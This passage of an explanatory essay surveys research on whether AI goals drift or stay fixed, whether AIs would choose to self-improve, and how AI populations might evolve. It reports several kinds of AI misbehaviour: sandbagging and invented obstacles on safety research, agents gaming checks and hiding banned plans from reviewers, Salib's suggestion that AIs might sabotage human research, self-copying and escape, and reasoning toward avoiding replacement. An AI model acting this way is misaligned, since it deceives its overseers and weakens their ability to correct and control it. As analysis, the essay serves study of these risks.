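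*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the agent can't prove its reasoning sound even before it changes anything, so the obstacle doesn't mean that the successor is less reliable than its parent. The paper suggests avoiding the problem by letting the second agent prove theorems but not act on them. For an AI that edits itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits.

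Assuming that one's future self is trustworthy doesn't work well either. For example, an agent might have to press a button once, on any day it likes. If each day it leaves the job to tomorrow's self because it trusts that self completely, it will never press the button.

### What later work recovered

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid Löb's obstacle in some cases, but said these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. Others have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about itself, and proposes two new ones that don't.

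A bigger change is to give up on proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. It defines an agent as trusting a later version of itself if the agent wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance. The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it learned anything about its situation.

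They first consider an agent that chooses its whole plan at once. If a plan's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because for every plan with a rewrite, another produces the same behaviour without one. This result comes rather easily because the agent has settled every later decision in advance, so it never has to trust a future self whose choices it can't foresee.

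An agent that decides one step at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to cooperate with itself. In one of their examples, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If the agent thinks there is a chance p that it pressed red the first time, then its second choice is worth:

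red: 5p

green: 10 × (1 − p)

It presses red whenever p is above two thirds, even though two greens would have given twice the reward. An agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues can prove that a step-by-step agent does not rewrite itself if they assume that such failures never happen, but they call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They present their results as sketches and say that the theory is a long way from yielding practical advice.

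Löb's theorem hardly affects today's AI systems, because none of them requires a proof before it changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced proof with a coding test, and companies test new models before releasing them. Tests leave some chance of error, and the errors can add up. Suppose that each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, and that nobody repairs a mistake. After 100 generations, the chance that the original goals have survived is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per generation, it would be about 90%. So even an AI that tries hard to preserve its goals could lose them over a long series of successors.

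### Systems with no written goal

All these theories describe an agent with a utility function that it can read, protect or replace. A neural network has no such function. Whatever goals it has are spread across billions of weights, and neither the network nor its developers can look them up. The network, or a person training it, could therefore change those goals without noticing.

Goals and preferences can even pass between models through data that appear to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment to find out when it works. It goes like this:

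1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers, until they have 10,000 clean examples.
3. They train a "student", which starts as the same model but never sees the instruction about the animal, on these numbers.
4. They ask the student 50 questions along the lines of what its favourite animal is, 100 times each.

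Before training, 8.9% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, mentioned a wolf. After this student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure rose to as much as 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, although they saw no effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

This could be serious if AI systems write much of the training data for their successors, because a filter for bad content would find nothing in a list of numbers. But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. With the smallest add-ons, the students' answers almost never mentioned wolves. The effect peaked at a medium size and was gone at the largest, where 10.3% of answers mentioned a wolf. It also disappeared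 when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead.

The effect also depended on a short text that introduces the model at the start of each conversation. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time had trained with a text that called it Qwen. Without that text, the figure was 12.9%. Another student, trained with a text that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that text and in 0.9% with a text that called it Qwen. In students trained with the name "Qwen", switching off the add-on only where the model processed that word removed most of the effect.

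Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on a trait. That makes it a fairly weak reason to fear that a large new model will inherit its predecessor's hidden goals, since developers usually train all the weights of such a model. Some concern remains, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. Testers can also very easily miss a preference that shows up in almost every answer after one opening text and vanishes after another.

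### Drift in agents that change themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for drift more directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, testing agents that improve by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

Researchers studied changes to weights in models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems. Every model they tested was less safe after this training. In a run of 200 training steps with a safety test after every ten, the decline was gradual, so there was no single bad update to catch and reverse. Some of these were base models, though, which developers hadn't yet trained to be safe assistants, so they had less alignment to lose. Another agent learned to use a computer by practising the things it had failed at. After this training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites.

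The memory results are more surprising, because the model's weights never changed. An agent that used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, worked through a set of real software bugs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the time without its notes but only 54.4% of the time with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

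Agents also drew bad lessons from past success. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of an agent's earlier work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave each one to seven leading models with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback before, at the expense of the user or the business. A service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for, because refunds had pleased earlier customers. A medical agent told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these histories to contain tempting shortcuts, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. However, they report similar results when agents built up their own histories.

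The results for tools are mostly about security. Agents made and reused tools with possible weaknesses in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time. These failures are dangerous, but they are careless mistakes and are little evidence of whether an agent's goals had changed.

Shao and colleagues' general description of such agents helps explain why safety declines. In words, it is:

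new agent = f(old agent, what it did, the feedback it got)

Designers choose the update rule f to get the highest scores on tasks. If the tasks are fixing software bugs, refusing to write harmful code earns nothing. An update that weakens this refusal and fixes one more bug counts as an improvement, so safety can decline even though this is nobody's goal, including the agent's. Developers have a fairly clear remedy, at least for harms they think to test for. They can include safety in the score or check it before accepting each update. If the decline comes from an agent's notes, they can restore the old behaviour by deleting the notes.

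These agents lost some of their caution but kept doing the tasks that people gave them, and none gained an ambition of its own. Losing caution is much less dramatic than a machine rewriting its purpose, but it could still be very harmful in a powerful system, because caution often stops an agent from pursuing an ordinary task by dangerous means. The drift occurred in 2025 models over short periods, and newer models may drift less or differently.

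### Fixed goals or drifting ones?

Only the theorem about realistic agents strongly supports the fear that an AI's goals will stay too fixed, and it applies only to an agent that can identify its own goal, foresee how an edit would affect it, and judge the result by that goal. The timing problem makes this fear less certain. The ignorant agent, the difficulty of trusting a successor, subliminal learning, and Shao and colleagues' experiments all support the fear that goals will drift. Menezes's inert machine would be an extreme case of drift.

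The same AI could have both problems, one after the other. Today's systems drift partly because they can't do what the theorem requires. Each more capable generation may get better at it, and an AI that became able to protect its goals would protect the ones it had by then, including any that had drifted. Its makers could correct drift much more easily before that point, while the system still had no strong reason to defend its changed goals.

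## Would an AI choose to improve itself at all?

An AI that protects its goals has to consider whether its successor would share them. Most accounts of AI danger assume that it would improve itself anyway. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees, arguing in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable AI threatens whoever builds it, even when the builder is another AI. If he is right, an AI smart enough to start Good's intelligence explosion might recognize that threat and choose not to.

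Salib accepts the usual arguments for worrying about AI, including instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, and points out that none of them depends on the builder being human. Suppose a paperclip-making AI builds a stronger AI to collect steel. If the new AI starts dismantling the computers its maker runs on and resists being disabled, the paperclip AI has the same problem that humans have in the usual arguments.

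### Why copying the objective doesn't help

The paperclip AI could have avoided this mistake by giving its successor the same objective it had. This looks like a big advantage over humans. Nobody can write down everything people value, but an AI's training objective is code that it could copy.

But if the copied code gives each AI credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two AIs will compete for the same metal. They could avoid that by sharing a single score. According to Salib, though, an AI may not end up caring about the objective it was trained on, and sharing a score can't fix that.

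Suppose training rewards an AI for making paperclips, and it makes them by bending wire. Every success involves bending, so the AI may come to value bending metal for its own sake. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The AI then trains a successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, earns large rewards for it, and comes to value casting. The successor is much better at the written objective, but the first AI wanted bent metal and is now losing its supplies to a more capable rival.

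In one simple case, an AI learned to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. Researchers rewarded it only for opening locked chests, which took one key each. There were always more chests than keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Salib thinks humans are another example. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but people who know this still care more about food and pleasure than about having descendants.

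The AI could try to copy its actual values instead of the written objective, but it would have to find them among billions of weights, which people can't do.

Some improvements don't need retraining. An AI could make exact copies of itself, which would have the same goals. But if its goal is to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, each copy is a competitor. The AI could also move to faster chips. Salib accepts that this is less risky, but he thinks the improvement would be fairly limited. He also thinks a mind running at a very different speed might develop different priorities.

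### Three abilities in six orders

Whether an AI would hold back depends, in Salib's account, on whether it can improve itself, see the risk of doing so, and align a successor with its own goals. An AI that can't see the risk has no reason to stop, while one that can align its successor has little to fear. The three abilities could arise in six orders:

| Order | What the AI does | Salib's danger rating |
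|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
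| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib's ratings aren't entirely consistent. In both orders that end with "improve", the AI can already see the risk and align a successor by the time it can improve itself. It should therefore behave the same way in both, but Salib rates one low and the other high.

Salib expects the third order, because he thinks each ability requires most of what the previous one does. To see the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it needs that understanding plus expert knowledge of machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder still, because there seem to be many ways to build a more capable AI and only a few preserve the builder's goals. Similarly, most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can advance the technology,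 and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could already explain the risk when Salib was writing, but it wasn't very good at AI research.

He also argues that if he is wrong about the order, there may be less to worry about for other reasons. If aligning AI were easier than improving it, people should work out how to align it soon, since they can already improve it. This is reasonable, but people would still have to use the solution before an AI with bad goals used it.

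Salib predicts that AI progress will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if the AIs have any say". AIs at that level would see the danger and stop improving themselves until they had solved alignment. People would be working on the same problem with roughly equal abilities and have a fair chance of solving it first.

### An earlier economic model

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He models a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. A paperclip AI starts out with no power. It could switch on a second AI that specialises in gaining power, but the second AI would then be stronger and take all the resources. The paperclip AI would make no paperclips, which is worse than making a few, so it leaves the second AI off.

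Salib points out that this result needs two strong assumptions. The first is that the AI can gain power only by creating a separate specialist, and the second is that it cannot align that specialist. Gans defends the second by arguing that a specialist could never be certain its job was finished, so it might keep gathering power just in case. He concedes that his result fails if a single AI can grow more powerful while staying committed to its original goal.

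The model also gives less support to a plateau than it first seems to. The model's paperclip AI switches on AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power to take its resources. So the paperclip AI would refuse to build a dangerous rival but would keep improving its technology.

### How good would the odds have to be?

Salib mostly treats aligning a successor as something an AI either can or can't do. In practice, an AI would probably have to judge the odds. Suppose the bending AI bends 100 tonnes of metal a year. A successor with the same goal would bend 300, and a successor with any other goal would bend none. If a is the chance that the successor shares the goal, building it is worthwhile when:

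300 × a > 100, so a > 1/3

The AI therefore doesn't need to have solved alignment, because a one in three chance of success is enough. The bigger the improvement, the lower the chance it needs. If the successor would bend 10,000 tonnes, the AI would need only a 1% chance. This is a serious problem for Salib's argument, because the successors a cautious AI would fear most could also be the ones most worth the risk.

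The best reply to this argument is that the AI could wait. If ten years of research would raise the chance of success from one in three to nine in ten, a patient AI should do the research first, since it would lose only a few years of extra metal. An AI that strongly dislikes gambling would also demand better odds.

But an AI can wait only if people let it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that its owners will soon replace it with a system that bends nothing, and that a successor could prevent the replacement. Staying as it is would then be worth only 40 tonnes a year, and the chance it needs falls to 40/300, or about 13%. Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models, and treats this as another reason for AIs to obstruct human research. It is also a reason for an AI to improve itself before it becomes obsolete.

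### Which AIs would hold back?

Salib's argument doesn't depend on the paperclip AI being afraid of dying, though the story about the steel collector makes it sound that way. An AI that cared about how much metal gets bent, but not about its own survival, would still have a reason to avoid a successor that preferred casting. Salib says that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a perfectly aligned successor.

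The argument is weaker for an AI whose goal isn't about itself. If it wants metal bent and doesn't mind who does the bending, its exact copies would work toward the same goal. It could run a thousand of them and get far more done without training a new model or risking its goals. Salib replies that large groups can behave in ways their members never intended, as companies and governments do. That is a fair concern, but the AI could reduce the risk by using copies for one task at a time and then deleting them.

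Salib expects AIs to have self-centred goals by default, because training has to reward an AI for what it does itself. This doesn't follow, because if the AI is the only thing making paperclips in its training environment, "make many paperclips myself" and "let there be many paperclips" earn the same reward. Training can't distinguish between these goals, just as it couldn't distinguish between making paperclips and bending metal.

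An AI that simply does what people ask is the hardest case for Salib's argument, and the closest to today's systems. He excludes tool-like AI that has no model of its own goals, although he calls the use of such tools to improve AI a serious danger. Today's models don't fit that description very well, since they can clearly explain the argument about successors, yet they still work on their successors when told to. Recognizing a risk is therefore not enough to make an AI hold back. It must also have a goal that the successor threatens and prioritize that goal over following instructions.

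### What happens when people ask

Models at Anthropic and OpenAI already do a lot of the work on their own successors, because people ask them to. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Progress at Anthropic shows no sign of a plateau, and METR estimates that its pace has roughly doubled.

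This doesn't strictly refute Salib, because current models may still be worse than an average person at some mental tasks, and nobody has given them a say in whether the work goes ahead. He also warned that people could waste the pause by pushing AI past human level themselves. But his prediction is much less reassuring once people are running the loop, because an AI that follows instructions will help to build its successor when asked, and its makers would already have lost some control over any AI that could successfully refuse.

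Salib goes further and suggests that a few capable AIs might cooperate to stop people from building superintelligence. They could prove their intentions by showing one another their code, and then corrupt researchers' data or put bugs in their programs. He says this might save humanity from itself. Perhaps it would, but a company that found its AI secretly sabotaging research would have good reason to call it misaligned, and couldn't assume the sabotage would stop there.

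There is some evidence of a model quietly doing worse work on AI safety research. Salib's argument would instead predict worse work on capabilities research, because an AI worried about more capable rivals should be more reluctant to help with it. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI report on a coding test with matched tasks. GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when the instructions presented the work as capabilities research, but only about 10% when they presented it as safety research. It also invented obstacles in real safety work. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, says there is no evidence of a strategy behind this, and that the model may just find safety tasks suspicious and not want to refuse them openly.

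### Can AI align other AI yet?

Salib's plateau would end once AIs learned to align their successors, so it matters how close they are to doing so. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery and obeying requests designed to get around safeguards. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix each failure in a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

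Each agent read earlier research and wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read one another's results and try again for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

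The best-scoring methods reduced all ten failures, even on tests the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues tried on models up to 4.7 times larger also worked. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one failure, and together they covered seven of the ten. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

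The comparison favors the agents. The researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the best AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is probably luck. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually they resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but a few agents tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

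A smaller experiment is closer to what Salib has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. So a model can do useful alignment work on a somewhat stronger one, at least when the starting version has already had some alignment training.

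In both experiments, people chose the behaviour they wanted and the tests for it. The AI in Salib's argument would have to align a successor with its own goals, which it may not be able to describe or measure. If it could align the successor, using the same skill that helps people align AI, it would lose its reason to pause self-improvement. Whether that was dangerous would depend on the AI's goals by then.

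Alignment research also involves deciding what is worth trying, and AI seems much weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick which of two AI-written proposals for safety research experienced researchers preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

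The human figure is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues estimated it by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in another discussion group. When they counted only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualified. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which research would work.

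AI does much better at designing experiments to improve AI. Sherburn measured this in *TasteVal* (2026), using eight open-ended research problems. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

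These results fit Salib's view that improving AI comes before aligning it, but they are not directly comparable. The models in TasteVal could learn from experiments, while those in TASTE had to judge a written proposal without trying it. Models may simply be bad at judging research in advance, whatever its subject. *rTaste* (2026) found that research agents were worse at judging their own proposed experiments than at coming up with them.

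The more important difference may be whether a task comes with a score. Chen and colleagues' agents did well at alignment when they had a score, but the researchers expect alignment to progress more slowly than capabilities, because some of the harder failures may appear only after days of work. New or rare failures may not have a test. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul argues that people will still have to decide which measures are worth improving, but could speed up automated safety research by building more tests, as AI companies already do for capabilities.

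## Would AI populations evolve interests of their own?

Salib's AI decides whether to build a successor, but natural selection doesn't require anyone to decide. If some AI systems leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble the originals, the traits that caused the difference become more common. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this process will shape AI. He expects the most influential systems to act as though their own spread mattered more than people do, even if nobody designed them to.

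### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks takes his test for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who gave three conditions:

1. Individuals vary. Companies, armies and hobbyists want different things from AI, so they adapt it in different ways.
2. New versions resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse files, data and methods.
3. Some variants spread more than others. Users adopt the AI systems that work best for them, and rival developers imitate those systems.

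This test does not mention genes, and Hendrycks applies it to web browsers. Chrome spread because people liked it, while Internet Explorer worked badly with newer websites and died out. Microsoft then built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

AI easily meets the conditions for natural selection, but so do web browsers, which nobody considers a threat. Hendrycks's argument therefore also depends on the claim that selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an individual spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its motives. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. Genes for this behaviour would soon outcompete a gene for kindness to all cubs, even though the lions don't intend to spread their genes.

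His main AI example is the limits that companies put on their agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Agents that only appear useful might spread for similar reasons, and so might agents that persuade their overseers that an off switch is a needless risk.

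*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish if it helps create a company that grows so complicated that only AI can run it. This is a very broad definition, since such an AI might serve its owners well for years. Selfishness in this sense is dangerous only if the traits that help AI spread also harm people, which depends on who or what decides which systems get copied.

### How fast could selection work?

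Even a small advantage can change a population quickly if the generations are short. Suppose that a variant leaves 5% more copies per generation than the ordinary version. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies then grows by a factor of 1.05 each time. To rise from 1% of the population to 50%, the variant has to bring that ratio from 1/99 to 1:

1.05ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 generations

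| Length of a generation | Time to reach half the population |
|---|---|
| 25 years, as in humans | About 2,350 years |
| One month | About 8 years |
| One day | About 3 months |

The figure of 94 generations depends on several assumptions. The advantage has to stay at 5%, since at 1% the same rise would take about 460 generations. Every copy has to inherit the trait. The variant must already have a foothold in a large population, because a single new copy can easily disappear by chance. Each generation must also be a full round of copying and competition. A monthly model release doesn't qualify, because the company isn't choosing the most prolific copies of last month's model and multiplying them.

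The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes. If people find and delete a share d of the variant's copies in each generation, the ratio grows by:

1.05 × (1 − d)

This is less than 1 whenever d is above about 4.8%, so catching one copy in 20 would be enough to stop the variant from spreading, as long as people can recognise it and want it gone.

### A trait that nobody paid for

Most of this debate has been theoretical, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which 20 AI agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions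 from one of the five most profitable survivors.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other market, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The surviving instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Agents came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

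The model makes more mistakes when it doesn't write out its working, so a market that selected for short answers also selected for wrong ones. The agents didn't plan this, since Pilgrim and colleagues told neither them nor the model that reworded the instructions how the market paid, and gave them no feedback. The rewording can't explain the fall in accuracy either, because when the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67%, although with only ten runs that rise could be chance.

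So selection can produce a harmful trait that nobody intended or put a price on. But this result depended on a market that paid for wrong answers, and a customer who checked the sums would have stopped buying. The experiment is therefore most relevant to work that customers can't or don't check, which is common. "Interests" can also mean very little here, since these agents had no wish to survive and no way of knowing that they could go bankrupt.

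### Dogs, wheat and chatbots

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions and that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures. But dogs and wheat also meet the conditions, and people decide which of them reproduce. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or keeping them from breeding.

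According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks changes what he means by natural selection partway through his argument. He uses a broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI will evolve, then draws a conclusion about selfishness that holds only when nobody controls the selection. They consider a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is thoroughly domesticated. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release after GPT-4, and they had good commercial reasons to want GPT-5 to be helpful.

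Hendrycks could answer that competition forces companies to cut corners even when they would rather not. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer in a competitive market because passengers wanted safe flights and regulators insisted on them. The Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in many more ways than an aircraft, and that its makers understand it less well. Still, people can breed for the traits they want without understanding the underlying mechanism, as farmers did with crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

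This convincingly answers the claim that competition alone will make AI selfish, but it is much less reassuring about safety in general, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People also breed fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI to kill. Farmers who didn't understand inheritance sometimes accidentally bred poisonous potatoes. The aviation market punished Pan Am because everyone could see what had happened and whose aircraft it was.

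A clever AI might also work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich call this argument circular, because the AI would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them. Their objection holds if evolution is supposed to be the original source of those aims. But an AI could acquire unwanted goals in training, as Salib's metal-bending AI does, and selection would then favour the systems that hid them best.

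### When would domestication fail?

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in the journal PNAS. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction, but Müller and colleagues are much more worried that breeder scenarios will turn into ecosystem ones.

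They think the comparison with farm animals hides an important difference. Breeders selected cows for milk yield, which doesn't affect whether a farmer can control them, but developers select AI for intelligence, which may reduce the advantage that keeps people in control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that developers have selected chess programs for skill for decades without making them harder to control. He is right that skill doesn't create a wish to escape. But chess programs aren't trained on human behavior or computer security. Developers deliberately train general models in both, and that training would help an AI escape if it had a reason to.

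Breeders can also select only for traits they notice. Müller and colleagues point out in their reply to Boudry (2026) that people judge a complex AI by its behaviour in tests, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. A million copies doing one task a day would fail this way about ten times a day. Tests can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by removing the markers the check relied on.

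Another difficulty is that AI has many breeders. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues expect some platforms to select for engagement and some criminals to select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that AI will evolve in one bad direction, just as different owners produced very different dogs. He adds that the harm from a deliberately addictive product, such as cigarettes, comes from the people who wanted it to be addictive. But whatever else they want, nearly all breeders want AI to be cheap, and pressure to be cheap ruined accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' second market.

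AI systems might also take over selection from humans. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry notes that people still set the coding tests that its agents have to pass. If an AI wrote the tests and picked the winners, it would be the breeder, and the population would come to suit it. This might be fine if the AI applied human standards accurately, but the domestication argument would give no reason to expect that, because it relies on humans doing the selecting.

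The clearest failure would be AI that copies itself without permission. Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and another in which language models broke into computers to copy themselves. Evolution didn't produce these abilities, and the copies still run on chips and electricity that people supply. But if AIs copied themselves and their copies inherited their differences, people would no longer be choosing which AIs were copied.

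Imperfect control could then make things worse. If people catch 10% of the copies of the variant with the 5% advantage, the variant declines, because 1.05 × 0.90 is only 0.945. But if a few copies are harder to spot and people catch only 2% of them, those copies spread, because 1.05 × 0.98 is 1.029. They could grow from 1% to half of the population in about 160 generations. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way. For this reason, the three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

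That standard is very demanding, and it is already impossible to meet for some models because their weights are public. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) make the more practical suggestion that regulators have a measurable test for when an AI system, including the software around the model, has become able to evolve. Strict controls would then apply only where they are needed.

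### Would escaped AI be like an invasive species?

TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* compares what might follow an AI's escape to a biological invasion. The comparison is helpful in one way, because an invasive plant or insect can do enormous damage without being clever. Müller and colleagues similarly mention the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. Escaped AI wouldn't need to outthink people to use up computing power and energy that they depend on.

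But an invasive species has evolved over millions of years to live without human help, whereas AI would escape with traits that people had chosen. Such traits can persist in the wild; a commenter on Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs still wag their tails. Escaped AI would also have to find powered computers whose owners didn't notice it or couldn't remove it.

An AI population might adapt much faster than any animal. Bacteria can pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model could go further by predicting which abilities it needs to survive and then finding code that provides them.

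Boudry accepts that AI will probably escape at some point and would be hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a real catastrophe. He thinks well-behaved AI would help hunt down the escaped AI. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he admits that humans drove several large animals to extinction.

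The history of computer viruses is weaker evidence than Boudry suggests. He and Friederich note in their earlier paper that most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation, so they hardly evolve, and new ones are written by people. Defenders have had decades of practice against human programmers, but very little against software that improves by itself. Boudry's prediction may still be right, particularly if defenders have better AI and far more computers than the escaped systems do.

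Competition is only one possible outcome. In a 2025 paper summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could one day become a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes once merged to form the first complex cells. They present this as speculation. Such a merger wouldn't necessarily be good for people, because in many mergers in the history of life the partners lost their independence.

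### Redesign doesn't need selection

An AI that deliberately rewrites itself can change without competitors or a long series of generations. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of evolution, keeps the two processes apart. In words, it is:

change in the average trait = (covariance of trait and number of copies) / (average number of copies) + average change from parent to copy

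The first term measures selection and is positive when versions with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers any change between a parent and its copies, including deliberate redesign. If every AI in a population left exactly one successor, the first term would be zero, but the population could still change completely through the second.

Redesign can also be much faster. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, modelled a population whose environment suddenly changes, so that only one individual in 10,000 still behaves in the best way. That individual's descendants grow about 8% faster per generation than the rest. Lo and Zhao measured how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of the growth it loses by behaving badly:

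| How the population adapts | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | About 145 |
| Selection, plus learning that offspring inherit | About 22 |
| The same, plus one attempt at redesign per generation | About 6 |
| The same, with ten attempts per generation | About 4 |

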